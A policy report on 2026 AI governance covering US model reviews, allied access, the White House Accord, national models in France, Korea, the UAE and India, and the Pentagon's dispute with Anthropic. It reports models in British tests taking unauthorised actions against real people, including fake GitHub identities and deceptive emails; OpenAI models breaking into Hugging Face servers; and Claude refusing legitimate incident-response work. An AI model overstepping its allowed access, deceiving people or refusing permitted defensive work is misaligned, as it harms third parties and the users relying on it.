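Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended the White House meeting. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups had asked for the framework to be published. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, made the same request in a letter to the White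 House.

Neither the government nor a company has to publish a review or even disclose that one took place, CBS News reported in September. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review because Altman said so, calling the process "productive".

In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed three questions as unresolved: which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments. No official text seems to have appeared since.

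A ban on foreign sharing during the review would matter most to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models. The institute would have to wait until the review ended, when a company might be days from launch. When Altman discussed Astra's review, he also mentioned working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere. That suggests OpenAI did not think cooperation with Britain was forbidden, but it doesn't show when British testers could receive a model.

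### Access for allied governments

Trump went to the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July amid a dispute over allied access to US AI models. Stanciuc (2026) described the dispute just before the meeting in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, drawing on reporting by Politico. Washington decided which allies could use the models most capable of hacking, and at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate them. European Union institutions had openly demanded access, while European countries were also working on their own defence AI. Stanciuc expected the subject to barely come up in the summit's official business.

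Allies were frustrated by the inconsistency of US policy as well as by their exclusion. Within weeks, the United States both widened allied access through Glasswing and imposed export controls on everyone abroad, and Stanciuc describes a policy that swung between the two. Anthropic's foreign customers had almost no notice of the controls. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer at the British firm Marks & Clerk, pointed out in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* that export rules for goods such as semiconductors generally set out the restrictions in advance so that businesses can plan around them.

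Both sides had good reasons for their positions. In an American government test, Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours. An ally would want to run the same test on its own networks before an enemy did. But officials in Washington would have reason to worry about a foreign service, even a friendly one, having a tool that can find flaws in American systems.

In one disputed account, an ally's access to an Anthropic model caused the June controls. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, some people claim that Anthropic had shared powerful versions of its model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. If so, officials expected to be able to veto foreign partners before any published rule let them. The competing account, in which Amazon reported a weakness in Fable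 5's safeguards, is more detailed but also comes from unnamed sources.

Neither Washington nor the companies seem to have published terms for individual allies, but the British institute's work gives some idea of what evaluators can do. Nolan reports that in July the institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important safeguards against hacking switched off, which an ordinary customer could not have done.

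The tests also showed why a developer or government might attach conditions to such access. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. These included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute built new network controls and real-time monitoring in response.

Permission to evaluate a model is much narrower than permission to use it. British testers can learn how well Mythos 5 attacks a network and warn their government, but a British hospital cannot use the model to repair its systems without its own access. American companies may favour the British institute partly for its expertise. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) describes the institute as far larger and more powerful than its American counterpart.

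Selective access for allies fits Farrell and Newman's chokepoint theory better than the June ban did, and it also matches the distance claim's prediction about a leader's exports. But a government worried only about misuse would also start with a few trusted institutions, so the policy does not show which motive matters more.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* says the accord has no legal force, no penalties and no agency supervising compliance. The companies agreed to four kinds of safety measure, and on 3 December they met members of the administration's AI task force to set dates. CNA (2026), a Singapore broadcaster, reported a White House statement describing the results.

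| Measure in the Accord | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls on models during training and deployment | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 |
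| An independent committee of the board | "Aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The auditors are therefore due a month before the minimum standards. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the Accord does not specify what the auditor must test. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter article, notes that the document is 308 words long and uses "should" throughout. The article also points to a line suggesting that the measures might later become law, which would favour companies that already have such teams and committees.

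President Biden obtained similar voluntary pledges in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, told Sanger that Biden's officials had known pledges would not be enough and followed them with an executive order. Sanger thinks the new Accord goes further because companies promised to embed outside experts who could raise the alarm. However, the National Law Review's description of the text mentions only a partnership with an external auditor or evaluator, so companies may have made the stronger promise elsewhere.

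The Accord concerns how companies supervise their own models. It does not settle who may use a new model, which allies may test it or whether a company may publish its weights. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, broadly welcomes the agreement but complains in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that it leaves companies unsure when the government can intervene and with what tools.

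Cato also mentions that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might provide indirect enforcement by punishing a company that breaks a public promise. The FTC was already investigating several AI companies for possible deception, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But it is harder to show that a company broke a vague promise than a precise one, so the December dates may be more useful to the FTC than the Accord itself.

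Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the group is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (about 1 February 2027). Clayton's appointment gives the intelligence agencies another senior role, after the June order gave the NSA's director the decision on covered models. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models instead, so that outsiders can question its decisions.

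Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic has proposed a bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to block a model, and no other agency could block one on its own.

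Under such a law, Commerce could not have stopped Fable 5 with a letter on 12 June. It would have had to persuade a judge that the reported weakness could cause harm on that scale. The draft would have less effect on requests like the one to OpenAI, because a company could still agree to limit its own release.

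## France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India: countries behind both leaders

Developers in France and South Korea published their best models in 2026, while those models were improving quickly. Neither government seems to have tried to stop a release. This fits the claim that countries far behind the frontier allow such openness, but Chinese models at least as capable were already free to download, so keeping a French or South Korean model closed would have withheld little. After the American order of June 2026, French and South Korean officials argued for national models that the US government could not switch off, though most of what they promised had no budget yet.

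### Mistral Large 4

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the leading French developer. It released its Large 4 model through an API on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 27 October as the date for the weights, but according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the company had promised them only by the end of the month. There is no sign that officials caused the two-day difference.

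Mistral used the three weeks for more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback. This raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. No evaluator seems to have measured in months how far France trails the leaders, so it is unclear whether France is a near or distant follower.

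Large 4 is much closer to the open frontier. Mistral reports that it beat Z.ai's GLM-5.3 by one percentage point on Terminal-Bench. Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index shows Large 4 at 51%, behind two other open models at 56% and 57%, although Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, called it the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. Chinese open models lead on the general Artificial Analysis index too.

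Mistral's releases do not fit the move from open to closed that the claim predicts. In February 2024 the company kept its best model, the first Mistral Large, closed and sold it only as a service, although better American models existed. In December 2025 it released a better model, Large 3, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and resell the model (Mistral, 2025). Because the company made these decisions, they are weak evidence of what the French government wanted.

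Mistral's terms have become stricter since then. It released Medium 3.5 in April 2026 under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, according to heise's *Mistral AI*. Large 4's licence allows commercial use and further training, but anyone offering the model as a service needs a separate commercial licence. This mainly affects cloud companies that would compete with Mistral, which suggests a commercial motive, because a government guarding a national advantage would care more about foreign armies than about rival hosting companies.

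Mistral also offers a specialised cybersecurity version only to selected partners, such as Orange Cyberdefense. It concedes that the public model could make real attacks easier. It reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests, though users with the weights may be able to undo these refusals.

European law regulates the release of large models because of the dangers they may pose. The EU's AI Act exempts freely licensed models from some duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Mistral's Large 4 has about 1 trillion parameters, of which about 52 billion are active at a time. It would cross the threshold after about 32 trillion training tokens, by the approximation used above for Chinese models. Mistral's documents do not give its classification. Developers of systemic-risk models have extra duties, but the Act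 does not forbid them from publishing the weights.

Much of Mistral's money comes from outside France. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung Electronics of South Korea. A year earlier, ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, had bought 11% of the company for €1.3 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). The French government does not seem to have objected to either investment. China was stricter when it reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, but Meta was buying the whole company, whereas ASML took a minority stake.

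Mistral's September round included public money through the Scaleup Europe Fund. The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation* lists the European Commission among the fund's backers, alongside companies such as the Spanish bank Santander. It is unclear how much of the money came from taxpayers.

### South Korea's national programme

The South Korean government lends computing power to teams competing to build a national model. Five teams entered the first stage in late 2025. The National Law Review reports that officials dropped the internet company Naver for relying on pre-trained components that were not its own. The start-up Motif Technologies later joined through a second-chance round. On 18 August 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT reduced the four remaining teams to three, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. It plans to choose the final two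 in early 2027.

The ministry eliminated Motif, the team with the highest score on the main international benchmark, the Artificial Analysis index. Motif 3 scored 47, compared with 37 for Upstage's model, 35 for SK Telecom's and 31 for LG's (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). But the index counted for only 25 of the contest's 100 points. Another 15 came from a Korean benchmark, 35 from experts and 25 from users, including 185 members of the public. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had done somewhat worse on usability and practical application. Motif filed an objection.

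This suggests that catching up with the frontier was not the ministry's only aim. It also wanted models that were built in Korea and that Korean industry and the public would use. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) describes a minimum standard of independence that the expert judges checked. The standard limits what developers may bring in from abroad, but not what they may export.

The ministry says that South Korea is narrowing its gap. 이's report for the news agency Newspim, *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*, gives the figures. In January, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the best Korean model by 19 points (51 to 32). In August, Claude Opus 5 led Motif 3 by 16 points (63 to 47).

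Those two comparisons probably use different versions of the index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, and the first closed model to reach that score was GPT-5.4, which came out after GPT-5.2. If the scale had not changed since January, GPT-5.2 would have reached it first, unless rounding hides a small difference. The fall from 19 points to 16 is therefore weak evidence that South Korea is catching up.

The same figures suggest that South Korea trailed the United States by at least four or five months. GPT-5.4 came out in early March and scored about 51 on the June scale. If the scale stayed the same until August, an American model had passed Motif 3's score of 47 by early March at the latest. The four Korean models appeared shortly before 11 August. The true lag could be much longer, and no evaluator seems to have published an estimate.

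All four teams released their models publicly. The ministry is proud of this, and according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*, Hugging Face praised the programme as a good example of government-led open-source policy. If South Korea is a near follower, less than a year behind the leaders, this openness is some evidence against the claim.

The earlier worked example offers a better explanation than the one-year cutoff. Motif 3 ranked sixth among open-weight models, so foreigners could already download better ones. The lead over rivals, L, and the wait for an equal open model, M, were both zero. Closing Motif 3 would therefore have gained nothing and caused a lasting loss of users, K, for a net value of −K. On this account, a Korean or French government would have a reason to close a model only once it was clearly ahead of the best open Chinese models, even if it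 was still far behind the best American ones.

### The United Arab Emirates and India

The UAE and India are further behind, though there is no good measure of how far. The National Law Review cites one count in which all 50 of the top-ranked foundation models came from the United States or China. Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2026 had 27 American, 19 Chinese and five Korean entries by 10 August, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *독파모 4개팀 AI 모델, 미 연구기관 ‘주목할 AI 모델’ 선정*. The UAE and India had no entries, but neither did France, so the list is only a rough guide.

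Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute published the weights of its Falcon 40B model in 2023 and soon dropped a demand for royalties. Later that year it released the larger Falcon 180B under a licence that barred other companies from offering it as a hosted service without permission. The UAE's models were well behind OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time. So countries far behind the leaders do restrict their models in some ways, although this restriction, like Mistral's, concerned who could sell the model.

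K2 Think, a reasoning model that the UAE released in 2025, was built on Alibaba's Qwen. Its developers will depend on Alibaba for a better base model unless they train their own, and China's draft controls could affect future Qwen releases.

The UAE also depends on American chips. It was outside the allied group in the 2025 Diffusion Rule, so it faced the rule's limits on advanced chips. In a July 2026 rule on the UAE, the Commerce Department acknowledged that it was not enforcing the 2025 chip controls, but it did not mention the controls on model weights. Formally, the closed weights of a very large model trained on American chips in Abu Dhabi could therefore still need an American export licence, while published weights would not. American law thus gives the UAE a reason to keep publishing weights if it builds a model far larger than K2 Think, regardless of how close it is to the frontier.

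India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees (10,372 crore) over five years for computing power, models and other support. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a national language model. A month later Sarvam published the weights of Sarvam-M, built by further training a small open model from Mistral. India thus started with an open model based on another follower's open model. This fits the claim, but it was also the cheapest way for a new company to begin.

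### How the June shutdown changed plans

President Emmanuel Macron of France raised the American order at the G7 summit on 17 June, five days after Commerce's letter to Anthropic. At a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, he warned of the consequences if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". He argued that this would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that relied on them, because customers would hesitate to depend on a service that could be cut off.

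According to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, the French president welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called its reaction "strictly nationalist". He wanted security agencies in democratic countries to cooperate, and the summit discussed access for "trusted partners", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed, but without a published amount, the promise was a statement of intent rather than new spending.

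India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, also complained. The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, citing the Financial Times, reports that he wanted democratic countries to have free access to advanced AI so they could protect their critical infrastructure. He was asking for access to American models.

South Korea has come closest to changing its programme. In August, Ryu linked the need for a strong national model to export controls, naming Mythos 5 and Kimi K3 as examples of the competition. Officials began discussing a new support scheme that would not be limited to a few winners, and Ryu promised details once the government had settled its budget, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 ‘3파전’*.

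The ministry had a more definite plan for computing power, which was to raise each surviving team's allocation of Nvidia B200 chips from 768 in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second. Segye Ilbo's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…최종 2팀 2027년 초 선정* puts the price at about 40 billion won per team for six months, or 120 billion won in total. The June shutdown may have contributed to this increase, but the programme was already giving more support to fewer teams.

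Mistral used the shutdown as a sales argument. Stock told Nolan that customers in regulated industries most often asked for business continuity, because they feared losing access to closed models. He and the chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also warned that China might restrict Chinese models. Mistral stands to gain from such warnings, but the US government had already cut off foreign users once, and the Chinese government had proposed its licensing rules two weeks before Mistral released Large 4's weights.

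### Renting, running or building a model

A government behind both leaders can rent a closed model, run an open one on its own servers or build a new one. For a rough comparison, the Korean figures of 40 billion won for 1,000 chips over six months work out to about 6.7 million won per chip per month. The examples in Large 4's documentation use eight graphics processors, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. The table assumes that every chip rents at the Korean price and leaves out staff, data and offices.

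| Option | Illustrative cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rent through an API | $3,000 for 1 billion tokens sent and 200 million received, at Mistral Medium 3.5's prices | The supplier or its government can end the service |
| Run Large 4 | About 53 million won a month (tens of thousands of dollars) | Weaker than the best closed models |
| Run Kimi K3 | About 430 million won a month | A successor may need Beijing's permission |
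| Build a model with 1,000 chips | About 6.7 billion won a month | The result may still trail free models |

The rental price is for a mid-sized European model, so a leading American one would probably cost more. For an agency with few requests, renting is still much cheaper than running its own servers all day. A busy agency can spread a server's fixed cost over many more requests.

A rented model can also be unavailable when its user most needs it, even without a government order. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during testing, Hugging Face's staff tried to use Anthropic's models to respond. The models refused much of the work because it resembled hacking, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai. A hospital or ministry under attack might want an open model in reserve, even if it normally uses a better closed one.

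A European open model may cost more to use than a Chinese one. Artificial Analysis found that the October preview of Large 4 cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar intelligence. Mistral says the final version uses 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3, which should reduce the difference, but cost also depends on the price per token.

Building a model, unlike running a downloaded one, gives a country control over later versions. Mistral trained Large 4 on its own 10-megawatt cluster in France, which Stock described as a fraction of what competitors use. To expand, it has borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris and committed €1.2 billion to another in Sweden. The Paris site will use Nvidia chips, as the Korean programme does. A country could keep using its national model after another order like the one to Anthropic, but an American limit on chips could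 still delay the next version.

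## Military and intelligence use of national models

The Pentagon asked more of American AI companies as their models became more useful. In 2024 it accepted their limits on military use, but in January 2026 it decided that every AI contract must allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, and the Pentagon barred it from defence work. As with export policy, the American lead alone cannot explain the change. Chinese military researchers have relied heavily on models that anyone can download, and France has a contract with Mistral.

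### How American companies came to work with the military

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. Meta prohibited military use of its open-weight Llama models, then made an exception in November 2024 for American national security agencies and their contractors. Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. No law required these changes, and the companies stood to gain government customers, so commercial interest explains the changes at least as well as official pressure does.

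American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Much of what the public knows about this use comes from a later lawsuit, in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the agencies began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

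Once Anthropic hands Claude Gov to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The Pentagon agreed to a usage policy, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

By January 2026 that policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon had worked under these restrictions without calling them a security risk, and had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

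### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

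Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. An agency might lawfully buy millions of people's location records, for example, and use a model to profile each person, which no team of analysts would have had time to do. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Better models might remove that objection, but they would not remove his objection to surveillance.

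The Pentagon mainly objected to letting a supplier decide how the military could use its model. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's terms would constrain the military beyond what the law required. He also said that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic had offered exceptions only if the Pentagon called the company in real time. A commander facing a swarm of incoming drones would hardly have time to wait for an answer. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore less about planned operations than about whether a supplier could rule any out in advance.

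On 9 January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services, ordering officials to include an "any lawful use" clause. The order did not single out the strongest models, which suggests that a model's position at the frontier did not prompt it.

Trust fell further after the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro that month. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a Pentagon software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Press reports that Anthropic put in the court record identified it as the Maduro operation, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to this use of Claude.

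Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He said many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The Act, passed in 1950, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

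### Two designations under two laws

That afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement the same day. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo.

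Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March under two laws. Section 3252 of the defence code concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on Pentagon work.

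These formal orders were narrower than Hegseth's announcement. A shipbuilder that used Claude only to write advertisements for civilian ferries would have had to stop under the announcement, but not under the orders. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the wider ban. The scope mattered to Anthropic because its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company estimated that the government's actions together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

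### The court rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the presidential directive, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation. The United States was then at war with Iran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against interfering with how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active conflict.

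On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a proper chance to respond. She also found that section 3252 is aimed at hidden sabotage, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon could choose another supplier, she wrote, but could not use this law to punish Anthropic.

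The timing and authorship of the Pentagon's risk assessment supported Lin's view. She noted in her order that Michael wrote the four-page document one business day after Hegseth had announced the result, although regulations gave that task to the under secretary for intelligence. The Pentagon's explanation also changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he mentioned only the danger of future updates. The government eventually accepted that Claude's technology was no riskier than that of any other "black box" AI model.

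On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks manipulates how it works. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that FASCSA does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the statute as requiring one.

The two courts drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's reported objection to a military operation. The refusal seems to be the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin considered minor. The researchers there were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic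 had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin also stressed that Anthropic had taken no action to stop the military operation. The appeals judges asked only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, an easier test for the government to pass.

The judges also disagreed about Anthropic's speech. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. The majority also treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure as harmless.

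By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. This is the weakest part of the government's factual case, because the Pentagon tests each replacement. But tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, and officials have a specific reason to worry about such behaviour when the developer openly refuses some military uses.

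The majority's reading could cover many suppliers besides Anthropic. If a drone maker designed its aircraft to block flights near civilian airports, the Pentagon might call that manipulation too. The Pentagon would still have to show a reasonable national security concern, but not that the supplier was hostile. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports.

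Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, says Lin overlooked the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported a rehearing, arguing that Anthropic's position strengthens the American advantage in AI, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

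The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have decided by late November whether to rehear the case.

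Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the section 3252 designation, but the FASCSA designation remains in force and is enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon work. According to Mondaq, contractors need not remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 20 November, Michael said on CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for its supply chain. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, but RedState lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed. Michael may have meant terms that Anthropic had already offered to drop.

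### A supply-chain risk with a model the government wants

Officials kept seeking Anthropic's help while calling it a risk. Hegseth considered declaring the company essential to national security days before he designated it a risk. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. According to CNBC, the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

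The contradiction grew in April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Amodei discussed collaboration with senior White House officials on 17 April, and the press reported around that time that the NSA had begun using the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had just ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products.

In May, Michael told CNBC that Mythos's ability to find and repair software flaws made it "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. He was distinguishing a tool for securing networks from a supplier that weapons and battlefield systems depend on. The distinction makes some sense, since neither of Anthropic's prohibitions would prevent the NSA from looking for flaws in its own software. But it doesn't explain why officials would let a company they suspected of sabotage supply a tool for examining sensitive systems.

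Lin thought it showed that the fear of sabotage was not genuine. Lin's argument is convincing for section 3252, which requires an adversary. The D.C. Circuit's theory avoids much of the problem, because a supplier's refusals do more harm if the military relies on its product. Under that theory, a model can be both valuable and risky, and a government might reasonably want it for some tasks but bar it from others. But the theory gives little support to Trump's order to every civilian agency or Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

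Officials' behaviour may have depended more on how far Anthropic was ahead of its American competitors than on the gap between countries. In February, Hegseth believed he could replace Claude with other companies' models, so excluding Anthropic seemed tolerable. Officials came back to the company after its Mythos model showed unusual hacking abilities. The NSA's early access fits the prediction that a leading country's security services will get its best models first, but officials would also want early access if they were worried only about dangerous hacking tools.

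### Chinese military use of open models

Chinese military researchers used an American open model before good Chinese ones were available. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by researchers from three Chinese institutions, including two under the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's main research body. They had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a system for processing intelligence and answering military questions. Meta said the use broke its terms, but it could not recall the weights.

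ChatBIT is evidence of research, not of use by troops. According to Reuters, ChatBIT's developers trained it on about 100,000 military dialogue records, a small amount for a language model. It still shows that an army can experiment with a foreign model against the wishes of the original developer.

By 2025, DeepSeek appeared far more often in Chinese military records. In June, a senior US official speaking anonymously told Reuters that procurement records of the Chinese military and affiliated defence companies mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. The official also claimed that the company had willingly helped the military, but published no evidence. In October, Reuters said it had seen a dozen tenders from military bodies that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The two counts do not contradict each other because they covered different organisations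 and records.

Some of the proposed uses were close to combat. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek and could carry out support missions on its own. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. These claims come from the vehicle's seller and the system's designers, and Reuters could not confirm whether all the products it found had been built.

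A tender also shows only what an office wanted to buy, which it may never have bought or used. Suppliers may mention DeepSeek because the name is fashionable. The most secret projects are unlikely to appear in public tenders, so procurement records probably overrepresent routine work such as translation and document search. The records also reveal little about DeepSeek's own role, because a military office can download the weights without telling the company. DeepSeek prohibited military use in its early model licence but released R1 under the standard MIT licence, which has no such prohibition.

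The change from Llama to DeepSeek fits the prediction that armed forces adopt domestic models as their country catches up, but it could equally have happened because DeepSeek was free and worked well in Chinese. These records also do not show that Beijing demanded more from DeepSeek as its models improved. The October 2026 draft, which would ban exports of high-performance agents for defence systems, does suggest that officials expect such systems to matter.

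### France's agreement with Mistral

In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral. It gives the armed forces, the ministry's departments and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, software and services. The ministry's defence AI agency manages the agreement, and the models are to run on French infrastructure. The ministry does not seem to have published the price or any limits on how the forces may use the models.

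The ministry could already have downloaded Mistral's Large 3 for free, but a contract can also provide engineers, maintenance, versions adapted to military data and unpublished Mistral models. The ministry seems to have been paying for continuing support as much as for the models.

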